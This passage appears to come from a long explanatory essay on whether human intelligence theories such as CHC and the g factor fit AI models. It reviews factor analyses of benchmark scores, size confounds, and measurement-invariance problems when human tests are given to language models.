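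The structure of differences between people could still happen to match the structure within each person. With height, for example, a short person in platform shoes can reach the same shelf as a taller person. In *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches*, Molenaar (2015) sets out two conditions that must hold before findings about one kind of variation carry over to the other. Each person's average and pattern of variation must stay constant over time, and everyone must follow exactly the same statistical model. A process that meets both conditions is called ergodic. Learning breaks the first condition because it changes people over time. Borsboom uses IQ to show how demanding the conditions are. If 20% of the population scored above 115, every individual would have to score above 115 on 20% of occasions.

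Researchers can also get a misleadingly simple answer when the conditions fail. In a simulation that Borsboom describes, Molenaar and two colleagues created artificial people whose mental structures had from one to four factors. A single factor was enough to account for the differences between these people, although it described most of them incorrectly as individuals.

*Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues, 2020) tested for the same mismatch in real people. The researchers paid 101 adults aged 20 to 31 to practise nine tasks on about 100 days over roughly six months. The tasks covered perceptual speed, working memory and memory for recent events, each with words, numbers and shapes. The researchers then calculated how each person's scores on the nine tasks rose and fell together from day to day. These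 patterns varied between individuals and differed greatly from the usual pattern of differences between people. The general factor was much weaker within individuals, though working memory contributed the largest share of the common variation both within and between people.

An evaluator with one AI system has the same problem as a psychologist with one person. Arthur Jensen, a prominent defender of g, accepted that it "could never have been discovered with N = 1" (quoted in Borsboom). Testing the same system every day wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a capacity that works equally well every day doesn't vary and so produces no factor. To find the parts of a mind, researchers have to isolate or disrupt them in experiments. The objection is therefore weaker against DeepMind's list, which draws on experiments and studies of patients, than against lists that rely on CHC theory alone.

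### Disputes over CHC theory

Psychologists also disagree about how well CHC theory describes the differences between people. Critics object that it explains little, makes few testable predictions, and is too closely tied to a single set of tests, the Woodcock–Johnson battery. They also say that independent researchers have not consistently reproduced its factors, and that nobody has shown it helps identify or teach children with learning disorders. The objection about learning disorders matters little for AI, but doubts about the factors matter a good deal because the AGI score gives each broad ability 10 of its 100 points, even if some turn out not to be distinct.

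Other critics accept that scores on mental tests correlate but doubt that a general ability is the cause. According to process overlap theory, each task requires several mental processes, and different tasks share some of them. On this account, the shared processes make scores correlate, and g is an index that summarises the scores. Schmank, Goring and colleagues set out to test this theory in *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* (2019). In the mutualism model, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, distinct processes strengthen one another as a person develops. For example, a child with a good memory might learn words faster, and a larger vocabulary might then make new information easier to remember.

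If the mutualism model is right, the correlations between human abilities depend partly on how children develop, so an AI system that developed very differently may not have the same pattern of strengths. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that benchmark scores correlate strongly with one another across 156 language models, but the reason could be quite different than in people.

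So far, statistics haven't settled the dispute. Supporters of process overlap theory often use network models, which link test scores directly to each other and don't need a hidden general factor. *Investigating the Structure of Intelligence Using Latent Variable and Psychometric Network Modeling* reports a reanalysis of scores from the fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used IQ test. Factor models and network models both generally fitted the data acceptably. The reanalysis could not establish which kind was better, because researchers had specified the structure of the factor models beforehand, while the structure of the network models came from a search.

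CHC theory's defenders value it mainly as a classification. McGrew writes that before Carroll's work, the interpretation of clinical intelligence tests was a "duct-taped mash-up" of selected observations, old theories refitted to new tests, and clinical lore. Defenders have also adopted network methods. *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* (McGrew, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) applied one to the Woodcock–Johnson scores of people aged 9 to 19. AI evaluators can use the classification without believing in g, particularly if they publish a separate score for each ability. They do need some evidence that the abilities are also distinct in AI systems, which studies of people can't provide.

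### Things that people can't do

A list of human abilities also need not include what no human can do. Burnell and colleagues add text perception to theirs, along with tool use and computer control, which they put in the same faculty as speech and movement. Including tool use creates a difficulty, because the score then depends on the software around the model and can change when the model doesn't. Burnell and colleagues compare this to deciding that a person has become more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

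Human taxonomies don't cover running many copies of the test-taker at once. Suppose an AI system solves a type of problem on 5% of attempts, and anyone can check whether an answer is right. A test that allows one attempt would suggest the system can't solve such problems. But the chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%, so a user who ran 100 copies would almost certainly get a correct answer. Copies can also divide up a large job. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system may be able to call on other AI systems, and they would test the whole arrangement together. Even so, a percentile that compares the arrangement with individual adults would be of little use for predicting what a thousand copies could do.

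A system's tendencies also need separate tests, because a model that can write secure code may still write insecure code most of the time. Psychologists list human tendencies, such as the "Big Five" personality traits, separately from abilities, and DeepMind's list also keeps the two apart.

Researchers can add missing entries to a list of human abilities and remove unsuitable ones, but they then rely on their own judgement. In *CDT*, Mo, Ma and colleagues (2025) started with 82 narrow abilities from CHC theory to make a list for labelling the instructions used to train language models. They removed abilities that involve sight, hearing or speech, those that amount to specialist knowledge, and those related to memory, which they considered less important for models than for people. They then added a few, such as logical analysis and breaking a problem into parts, bringing the list to 16.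 Induction was so broad that it seemed to apply to all sorts of instructions, so they replaced it with three narrower abilities, for a total of 18.

Hendrycks and colleagues also started from CHC theory but gave memory three of their ten components. An evaluator using the list of 18 would have had no heading for GPT-5's inability to remember anything between sessions. Other researchers share some of Mo and colleagues' doubts about memory. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes working memory and processing speed as not very insightful for AI systems, and uses an extended version of Tolan and colleagues' list instead. A list fixed in advance offers less protection if each group can revise it for AI and reach a different result.

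Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind concede much of this. They call their list of ten faculties a starting point and say they never intended it as a definitive account of cognition. They think some parts of human cognition are probably irrelevant to AI, and they are certain that AI systems will develop abilities that don't fit the list. They also want developers to test a system on the actual work it will do before deploying it. Their narrower claim is that a system that lags behind people in any of the ten faculties can't match the generality of human intelligence. This could be true even if the list leaves out a great deal. But doing well in all ten wouldn't show everything a system can do, since it might have other abilities, including dangerous ones, that nobody had tested.

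### Gaps that the lists reveal

An incomplete list of abilities can still show that researchers are neglecting some of them. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) compiled 14 domains of ability from psychology textbooks and research, with some additions for AI, and used them to sort papers from four major AI conferences between 2023 and 2025. Of the 31,505 papers screened, 15,934 were about language models. Three AI models labelled every paper independently, and a fourth decided the 8,583 cases in which they disagreed too much. A paper counted as a direct study of an ability only if the ability was central to it, and it could count towards several domains or none.

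| Domain | Share of the 15,934 papers that study it directly | Number of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Language: meaning and structure | 22.3% | 3,551 |
| Reasoning | 21.3% | 3,388 |
| Planning and decision-making | 13.5% | 2,149 |
| Perception | 12.3% | 1,954 |
| Memory | 5.7% | 916 |
| Attention | 4.5% | 722 |
| Language: use in context | 3.5% | 560 |
| Metacognition | 3.0% | 482 |
| Social reasoning and interaction | 1.8% | 281 |
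| Emotion | 1.0% | 162 |
| Theory of mind (working out what others think and feel) | 0.7% | 114 |
| Moral reasoning | 0.6% | 100 |
| Cultural competence | 0.6% | 95 |
| Creativity and innovation | 0.5% | 75 |

The small categories also overlapped. Of the 114 papers on theory of mind, 62 were also about social reasoning, so only 333 papers, or 2.1% of the total, directly studied either. Research within a domain was often narrow. Almost all the papers on attention (717 of 722) dealt with selecting relevant information, but only 158 dealt with sustaining attention over time. All 100 papers on moral reasoning covered moral judgement, but only 11 covered acting on it.

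These counts are more reliable for the large categories than for the small ones. Two experts checked a sample of 50 papers, with an agreement of 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A sample that small would contain few papers, if any, on a subject as rare as theory of mind. The counts also measure how much researchers study an ability, and AI systems may have abilities that are rarely studied.

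Fang and colleagues' results partly agree with the gaps that DeepMind identified in existing tests. Social cognition, metacognition and attention are among those gaps, and the conference papers rarely studied them. But planning, which DeepMind includes under executive functions, was the third most studied domain. Learning was another of DeepMind's gaps, but Fang and colleagues have no separate domain for it, so their count couldn't show whether researchers neglect it.

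Sorting by ability also depends on knowing what a benchmark measures, and its name may be a poor guide. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, investigated ten popular benchmarks by damaging language models in specific ways. They defined ten abilities, partly based on CHC theory, and had an AI model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. They used the questions to find the roughly 1% of weights (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) in certain layers that mattered most for that ability, set those weights to zero, and gave the damaged model the benchmark. The impact of an ability is

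(original score − damaged score) / (original score − chance score)

For example, if a model's score on a test with four options per question fell from 70% to 52%, the impact would be the 18-point drop divided by the 45 points between the original score and the 25% expected from guessing, or 0.4. A value near 1 means that the benchmark depends heavily on the ability.

Every benchmark drew on more than one ability. GSM8K, the set of school word problems that Hendrycks and colleagues accept as evidence of arithmetic, depended most on recalling knowledge and understanding how things in a passage relate. Quantitative reasoning had only a moderate effect. These results come from a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the same weights may serve several purposes, so the method can't separate abilities cleanly. Still, the results suggest that an evaluator who classifies GSM8K as a mathematics test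 could overestimate how well a set of tests covers quantitative reasoning.

### Maps based on jobs

Evaluators can avoid theories of the mind by listing the work that people do. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, describes the tasks in each job as well as the abilities it requires. In GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, AI models complete assignments based on the work of real professionals, such as writing a legal brief, and experts compare the results with human work. The list of occupations comes from the economy, so an evaluator can say which jobs a benchmark includes and how much they contribute to national output, but no comparable outside list exists for mental abilities.

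A job-based test is better at showing whether a system can do a piece of work than at explaining why it failed. A poor legal brief might result from weak reasoning, missing knowledge or a misread document. Burnell and colleagues regard job-based and ability tests as complementary, since ability tests help explain failures and job-based tests help predict economic effects.

Maps based on jobs, much like factor analysis, overlook abilities that everyone has, because job descriptions concentrate on what a particular job requires. An accountant's job description doesn't mention remembering yesterday's conversation with a client. An AI system without long-term memory could therefore do well on assignments that fit into one session and still be a poor replacement for an accountant. Lists of occupations also leave out activities that nobody does for a living, including most of the harmful ones,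 and work that only becomes practical when a company can run thousands of copies of a worker.

Some researchers combine the two approaches by working out which abilities a job needs and then testing AI systems for them, which Tolan and colleagues made possible by linking work tasks to benchmarks. This works only if the tests are hard enough. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) rates the questions in a set of existing benchmarks by how much they demand of eight abilities. Every question required some language ability, but 97% required it only at level 1 or 2. Few questions reached level 4 for any ability and none reached level 5, so even a perfect score would not show how well a system could handle the most demanding work.

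## Do AI models' scores fall into the same factors as people's?

Researchers have factor-analyzed AI models' test scores, as psychologists did with people's, to find out whether the abilities in CHC theory are also distinct in AI systems. Models' scores on different tests usually correlate even more strongly than people's, and most studies find one dominant factor. The narrower factors differ from study to study and don't match the broad abilities of CHC theory.

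### How to run a factor analysis on models

Studies arrange the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Some then apply factor analysis, as psychologists do, and others use principal component analysis, a similar method with a slightly different purpose.

The first principal component is the weighted sum of the benchmark scores that varies most from model to model. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A component therefore summarises the scores including their noise, whereas a factor reflects only what the benchmarks share. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that principal component analysis in effect sets the factor model's noise term to zero.

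The percentages of variation explained in factor analysis and principal component analysis aren't directly comparable, especially when there are few benchmarks. Suppose every pair among five benchmarks correlates 0.6. In a one-factor model, each correlation is the product of two equal loadings, so each loading is the square root of 0.6, or about 0.77, and the factor explains 60% of the variation in scores. The first principal component explains (1 + 4 × 0.6) / 5, or 68%, because it also includes some of the variation specific to each benchmark. If the five benchmarks were uncorrelated, there would be no common factor, but the first component would still explain 20%.

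The researcher also has to decide how many factors to keep. In the example, the first component has an eigenvalue of 3.4, which means it accounts for as much variation as 3.4 single benchmarks. Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1. Parallel analysis, which is usually stricter, generates random tables of the same size and keeps only the components with larger eigenvalues than those from the random data.

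### The first studies

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of language tests. They found three moderately correlated factors, which together explained 82% of the variation in scores. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word in a text). The sample was small, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.90. However, a second statistical method produced similar groups of tasks.

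Instruction tuning (further training to make a model follow requests) also affected the three factors differently. Tuned models tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling. For example, on a scale where the average model scores 0, the original version of GPT-3 curie, a mid-sized OpenAI model, scored 0.10 on the language-modelling factor and the tuned version scored −0.99, while their reasoning scores hardly differed. This is better evidence of separate abilities than a correlation, because it shows one ability changing without the other.

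In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) directly tested whether models' scores follow CHC theory. They collected the results of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They assigned 12 tests to four of the theory's broad abilities: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge.

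The expected structure, with a general factor above these four abilities, gave two of the abilities negative unexplained variance, which is impossible. The grouping was a poor match for the correlations between tests. HellaSwag, in which models choose the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, and a set of elementary mathematics questions were both supposed to measure fluid reasoning. HellaSwag correlated only 0.45 with the mathematics questions but 0.95 with a reading test.

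Ilić and Gignac settled on a general factor and one narrower factor that combined reading with knowledge. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variation in scores, compared with the 40 to 50% they give as typical for people. They suggest the share is higher partly because models can take very long tests without tiring, which makes their scores more reliable, and partly because the tests were less varied than a human test battery and included no spatial tasks. They call the general factor "artificial general ability", leaving open whether it reflects intelligence or just what the models were taught.

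Ruan and colleagues, whose 2024 work Kearns describes, applied principal component analysis to 77 models' scores on seven benchmarks. The first component explained about 80% of the variation, and the first three explained 96.7%. These three components predicted how models would do on more complex tasks more accurately than the models' size or the amount of computation used to train them did. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar pattern in Danish, with one component explaining 75% of the variation across eight kinds of test.

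### Newer studies with more models or tasks

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* used a form of factor analysis on 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also reports a single factor in Hugging Face's public rankings, but its analysis fit well only after allowing some pairs of benchmarks to share something beyond that factor, such as a dependence on accurate recall of knowledge.

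A general factor can appear even when all the tests are meant to measure similar abilities. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six domains of creativity and found one factor that explained 81.5% of the variation. The figure was still 76.8% after the researchers removed the variation associated with fluid reasoning. They conclude that the creativity factor is not the same as fluid reasoning, though something else could still raise all six scores together.

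The first component captured less of the variation in a more varied set of benchmarks. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with scores on at least eight of them. The first component captured about half of the variation. The second was only just larger than would be expected from random data, according to parallel analysis. Models scored high on it if they were good at using computers and completing long tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the title. They date from 2024 and 2025, and later versions may not have the same weaknesses. Epoch AI filled in missing scores using the results of similar models, which may have exaggerated the patterns.

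Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found more factors than anyone else. They tested 60 models on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors, which they call skills:

- general language understanding
- judging whether one sentence follows from another, and avoiding bias
- comprehension of long documents
- truthful responses to instructions
- specialist knowledge
- social and ethical judgement
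- precision and fidelity to a source
- graduate-level reasoning

Two language models proposed these names after reading summaries of the tasks with the highest loadings. Some of the factors did not match the usual task categories. Summarising news articles and answering questions about a passage both depended on comprehension of long documents. Mathematics had no separate factor, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems, had loadings of 0.46 on specialist knowledge and 0.39 on precision. The factors also varied in strength. The highest loading on social and ethical judgement was 0.38, so that factor explained only about 14% of the variation in scores on that task.

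### How size alone can produce a general factor

The largest models in these studies have hundreds of times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest. Suppose eight models take a mathematics test and a history test. The small models average 40 on both, and the large ones average 70. On each test, each model also scores 5 points above or below the average for its size, for reasons unrelated to the other test.

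| Model | Size | Mathematics | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small | 45 | 45 |
| 2 | Small | 45 | 35 |
| 3 | Small | 35 | 45 |
| 4 | Small | 35 | 35 |
| 5 | Large | 75 | 75 |
| 6 | Large | 75 | 65 |
| 7 | Large | 65 | 75 |
| 8 | Large | 65 | 65 |

The correlation between the tests is exactly zero among the four small models and among the four large ones. Across all eight, the covariance is 225 and each test's variance is 250, so the correlation is 225 / 250, or 0.9. With five tests built this way, a single factor would explain 90% of the variation and the first principal component would explain 92%. That is as strong as any general factor in the literature, but once we know a model's size, its mathematics score doesn't help us predict its history score.

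Age would have the same effect on people. If psychologists tested children aged 5 to 15 and ignored their ages, older children would do better on nearly everything, and the general factor would be very large. Test developers avoid this by comparing children only with others of the same age. Most studies of AI models don't make a similar adjustment.

Kearns investigated how much of the general factor in real models comes from size, using 4,395 models from Hugging Face and 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. The average correlation between scores on the sets was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of the number of parameters, so most of the correlation remained. Models with the same number of parameters may also differ greatly in the quantity and quality of their training data, which this adjustment doesn't account for.

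*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) made a similar adjustment for release date, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Among 19 models with scores on all five chosen benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variation before the adjustment and 77% after.

Kearns also proposes a "structured capabilities" model that builds size into the factor analysis. It assumes that each AI model has several abilities, which depend partly on the logarithm of its size and determine its scores through an S-shaped curve like the one in item response theory. An error term covers what is specific to each set of questions. In an ordinary factor analysis of the same data, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation and a second for 16%. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in the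 ordinary analysis was largely a proxy for size.

The results only partly support this conclusion. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and its three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve was enough to break up the dominant factor. Size explained only 47% of the variation in that factor. The factors in the structured model can correlate with each other, as the broad abilities in CHC theory do, so the split doesn't rule out a general factor above them. The structured model made smaller errors than principal components when predicting scores on a set of questions left out of the analysis, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

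The general factor could be linked to model size and still be real. If extra parameters make a model better at nearly everything, then models do differ in general capability, and size is one of the causes. The eight-model example shows only that a strong general factor doesn't require a single mental process used in every task.

### Why a general factor in models need not be human g

Models have other things in common that people don't. Krakauer notes that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so their scores may correlate because of shared data rather than a shared way of thinking. Developers also know which benchmarks customers and journalists look at, and improve their models on all of them at once. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests.

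Many models are also closely related, because developers often train an existing model a little further or merge two models into one. Copying every row of the results table ten times would leave the correlations unchanged but make the sample appear ten times larger, so a chance pattern could look like a firm result. Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates for this reason and found much the same factors in samples of 591, 1,599 and 2,415 models. However, they identified duplicates partly from the models' names, and two models with different names can still be derived from the same model.

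Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark results. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at apparently unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. This resembles the dispute between Spearman, who proposed a general factor, and Thomson, who proposed many small components, except that companies choose which abilities to develop in a model.

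The history of AI offers examples of both. DeepMind's AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and overtook specialised systems on many language tasks. Epoch AI sees the pattern in Claude's scores as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Companies' heavy spending on training data for particular industries also suggests a contingent world, though such training might still improve performance on other tasks.

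The answer affects how far we can generalise from a benchmark. In the deep world, high scores on tested tasks are good evidence about performance on untested ones, whereas in the contingent world they are good evidence only about tasks that developers have also worked on. Epoch AI suggests testing which world we are in by checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained for correlate with general capability. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the training data contained.

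### Why studies disagree about the number of factors

| Study | Sample | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 models, 27 tasks | Factor analysis | Three correlated factors, 82% of variation |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | Factor analysis | General factor, 65.6%, and one narrower factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 models, 7 benchmarks | Principal components | First component, about 80% |
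| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores | Principal components | First component, about 50%; second borderline |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 models, 44 tasks | Factor analysis | Eight uncorrelated factors |
| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 sets of questions | Factor analysis with size and an S-shaped curve | Three large factors and two small ones |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | Principal components | First component, 90%, or 77% after adjusting for release date |
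| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | Factor analysis | One factor, 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 models, 6 domains of creativity | One-factor extraction | One factor, 81.5% |

The findings disagree partly because the studies used different tests. A narrow factor can appear only if at least two or three tests measure it, so a set of five benchmarks can reveal few such factors. Burnell and colleagues' language-modelling factor came from four tasks that all involved predicting text, and it would not have appeared without them. Scores also correlate across subjects. In Epoch AI's separate comparison of 15 benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.79 within a category such as mathematics or coding and 0.68 between categories, which is a small gap if the categories are meant to represent different abilities.

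Correlations are also higher when the models span many years, as Epoch AI warns, because a model from 2019 will score below one from 2025 on almost any test. Krakauer found that the first component explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% from September 2024 onwards, when models trained to reason at length appeared. This could mean that models were becoming more specialised, but the later figure comes from only four models.

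As further evidence of specialisation, Krakauer reports that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative after the first component was removed, with an average of −0.24. But the five benchmarks had almost equal weights in that component, so removing it leaves roughly how far each score is above or below the model's own average. These differences must cancel out for each model, which with five benchmarks forces the average correlation to about −0.25 whether or not models specialise. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative, including those between competition mathematics and graduate-level science and between school word problems and coding.

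Researchers also use different rules to decide how many factors to keep. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule, which keeps components with eigenvalues above 1, and required the factors to explain 85% of the variation. With 44 tasks and only 60 models, even random scores would usually produce more than a dozen such components, so Kaiser's rule does little to exclude noise. However, all eight of their factors reappeared when they left out a random 30% of the models, which supports their solution. Their method also assumes that the skills are uncorrelated and favors solutions in which each task depends mainly on one skill. This tends to divide a general factor among the skills, so finding eight skills this way doesn't contradict a study that finds one general factor.

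Scores near the top or bottom of a test can create factors that reflect difficulty. Small models fail all the hard tests and large models pass all the easy ones, so hard tests correlate with each other, and so do easy tests, even if they all require the same ability. Fitting an S-shaped curve to the scores reduces this problem but may not remove it. In Kearns's structured model, the first factor rises at small model sizes, the second at larger sizes and the third mostly in the largest models. Kearns interprets the factors as different abilities, from simple counting to keeping track of many steps, but they could also be levels of difficulty.

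### One score or many

If one factor explains most of the variation, a single number is a reasonable way to rank models or track progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, combines results from 41 benchmarks on one scale, so Epoch AI can compare models released years apart even when they share few tests. Burden and colleagues' proposal for the EU also uses principal components.

A single number is less useful for predicting how a model will do on a particular test. The typical error is the standard deviation of models' scores on that test multiplied by the square root of the unexplained share of the variance. If the general factor explains 75% of the variance, the multiplier is the square root of 0.25, or one half, so on a benchmark with a standard deviation of 20 points, predictions would typically be off by about 10 points. That is accurate enough to tell a weak model from a strong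 one, but not to choose between two leading models for a specific job.

A profile of several scores can show differences that an overall ranking hides. Maimon and colleagues describe two models with nearly equal ratings (1322 and 1316) on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. The models differed substantially on the eight skills. However, across 13 models, the average of the eight skill scores correlated less strongly with the Arena ratings (0.73) than a plain average of the task scores did (about 0.86).

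None of these studies supports weighting ten human abilities equally in an AI system's total score, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. But they also don't show that the ten components are useless, because factor analysis can't detect an ability that every model lacks, just as it can't detect one that every person has. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, so in a sample of models like these, memory scores wouldn't correlate with any other scores, and the analysis would find no memory factor.

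## Does a human test measure the same ability in a model?

Suppose a model and a twelve-year-old both get 46 out of 60 on the fractions test. If the test works the same way for both, they know fractions equally well. But the child may have lost marks by running out of time and the model by misreading diagrams, in which case their scores don't show that they know fractions equally well. Psychologists have the same problem when they give a test to people who speak another language or grew up in another culture, and they have developed ways to check for it. Factor analyses of benchmark scores can't replace these checks, because they compare models only with other models.

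### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if test-takers of equal ability have the same chance of each result, whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues use the formal definition that William Meredith published in 1993:

F(x | ξ = y, g) = F(x | ξ = y)

As in the one-factor model, ξ is ability. The group is g, and F is the probability of a score of x or lower. The equation has to hold for every score, ability and group. Once we know a test-taker's ability, learning whether it is a person or a model shouldn't change our prediction of the score.

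Psychologists usually check this in stages. They fit the one-factor model to each group separately and compare the results.

| Grade of invariance | What must be the same in both groups | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items depend on which factor | Using the same names for the factors |
| Metric | Also the loadings (λ) | Comparing how the factor relates to other things |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts (α) | Comparing the groups' levels of ability |

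Meredith's definition is stricter than all three, since it also requires the noise to follow the same distribution.

Comparing a model with people requires a test that has the same intercept for both. Suppose people of average ability score 60 marks on a mathematics test (the intercept) and each standard deviation of ability adds 7.5 marks (the loading). If the loading is the same for models but a model of average ability scores 70, perhaps because models never make slips in arithmetic, a tester who assumed the human intercept would overestimate that model's ability. The tester would put it at (70 − 60) / 7.5, or 1.33 standard deviations above average, which is an IQ-style score of 120. The test would still rank models correctly against each other. If the loading for models were zero, it couldn't rank them, because their marks would not depend on their ability.

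### Differential item functioning

Invariance can also fail because of a few questions. Differential item functioning occurs when test-takers of equal ability in different groups have different chances of answering an item correctly. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) describes the uniform version, in which the item is harder for one group by the same amount at every level of ability. A difference in average scores isn't enough to show differential item functioning, because it may reflect a real difference in ability, as when pupils who have studied less French do worse on every French question.

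In the example below, people and models all have an ability of 0 and take a three-item test. Their chances of answering each item correctly come from the Rasch model, in which only the gap between ability and item difficulty matters.

| Item | Difficulty for people | Difficulty for models | A person's chance | A model's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problem | −1 | −1 | 73% | 73% |
| Logic puzzle | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
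| Counting shapes in a picture | −2 | 1 | 88% | 27% |
| Expected total | | | 2.11 | 1.50 |

The picture item functions differently for models than for people, which lowers the models' expected total by 0.61, to 1.50. A person with that expected total would have an ability of −1, so a tester who applied the human difficulties to the models would underestimate their ability by one unit.

The example assumes we know the abilities are equal, but a real tester wouldn't know that. The models would give the same answers if their ability were −1 and the three items had difficulties of −2, −1 and 0 for them, in which case all three items would function differently. Psychologists deal with this by choosing anchor items, which they assume work the same way in both groups, and measuring the other items against them. That assumption is usually reasonable for two groups of schoolchildren, but it's much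 harder to say which items could be anchors for people and models.

Small changes to a test can also have large effects. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared models' answers to the same questions in English and in other languages. On MGSM, a set of school word problems, an average of 48% of the items functioned differently from their English versions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, the average was 32%. Difficulty shifted by an average of 1.14 units on MGSM and 1.50 on MMLU, compared with 3 units for the picture item in the example.

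### The case against human tests

Sühr and colleagues (2025, revised May 2026) want researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests and to develop tests specifically for AI. They compare the current practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but nobody would conclude from a reading of zero that the robot is dead.

Sühr and colleagues give two reasons why a score might lose its meaning. The loadings and intercepts of a human test come from a particular population, so they may be wrong for a model. The trait may also have no counterpart in a model, since psychologists developed the concept by observing people with bodies and social lives. Sühr and colleagues argue that invariance is a necessary condition for comparing models with people, so whoever makes the comparison should test for it first. They don't claim to have proved that models lack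 intelligence or personality.

They extend the argument to comparisons between models. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a developer can raise a model's average more by training it on law than on chemistry. They argue that it would be absurd to say the legal training had increased the model's general intelligence. They accept MMLU for ranking models but not as a measure of a general trait.

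A model can get a human-like score on a personality questionnaire by giving the same answer to every question. These questionnaires often reverse half of their statements, so that agreeing with "is talkative" raises the score for extraversion and agreeing with "tends to be quiet" lowers it. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything gets 4 on the ordinary statements and 2 on the reversed ones, for an average of 3. That would look typical for a person, since the averages for the five main traits in one human sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66.

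GPT-4 answered a questionnaire on the Big Five traits 100 times. One statement, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, is meant to measure open-mindedness. Its loading on that trait, which measures how strongly the two are related, was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 in GPT-4's answers. Squaring these loadings shows that open-mindedness accounts for 36% of the variation in people's answers to the statement but only about 6% of the variation in GPT-4's.

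This experiment treats 100 runs of one model as 100 people. The runs differ only because the model's word choice is partly random. On 18 of the 60 statements, every run gave the same answer, so the researchers had to drop them. Differences between people are of another kind, and it would be surprising if they had the same structure as differences between runs. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating runs as people is debatable, but report that invariance also failed when they created variety in other ways, such as by telling the model to play different characters. They don't think researchers have settled whether a model should count as an individual or a population, or what a representative sample of models would be.

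### Most of the direct evidence concerns personality and attitudes

Other direct tests of invariance reached similar results, but they also involve personality. The same group's earlier paper, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), concluded that using human personality tests on the models of the time was futile. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises the problems found when three models took a Big Five questionnaire. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Their answers didn't group into the five traits, and the human factor model fitted them badly even where the answers looked consistent.

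Loadings also vary from model to model. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared four models that simulated people from demographic details. For each pair of models, between 16 and 22 of the 44 items in a personality questionnaire had different loadings. Sühr and colleagues cite research by Jung and colleagues in which models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality didn't match how they ranked on related practical tasks.

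None of this shows that ability tests fail in the same way. A personality questionnaire has no right answers, so a model can agree with everything or choose whatever sounds most respectable, but neither helps on a vocabulary test. The evidence on abilities is also less direct, because researchers have mostly compared total scores, types of error and question difficulty, without testing whether loadings and intercepts are equal for humans and models.

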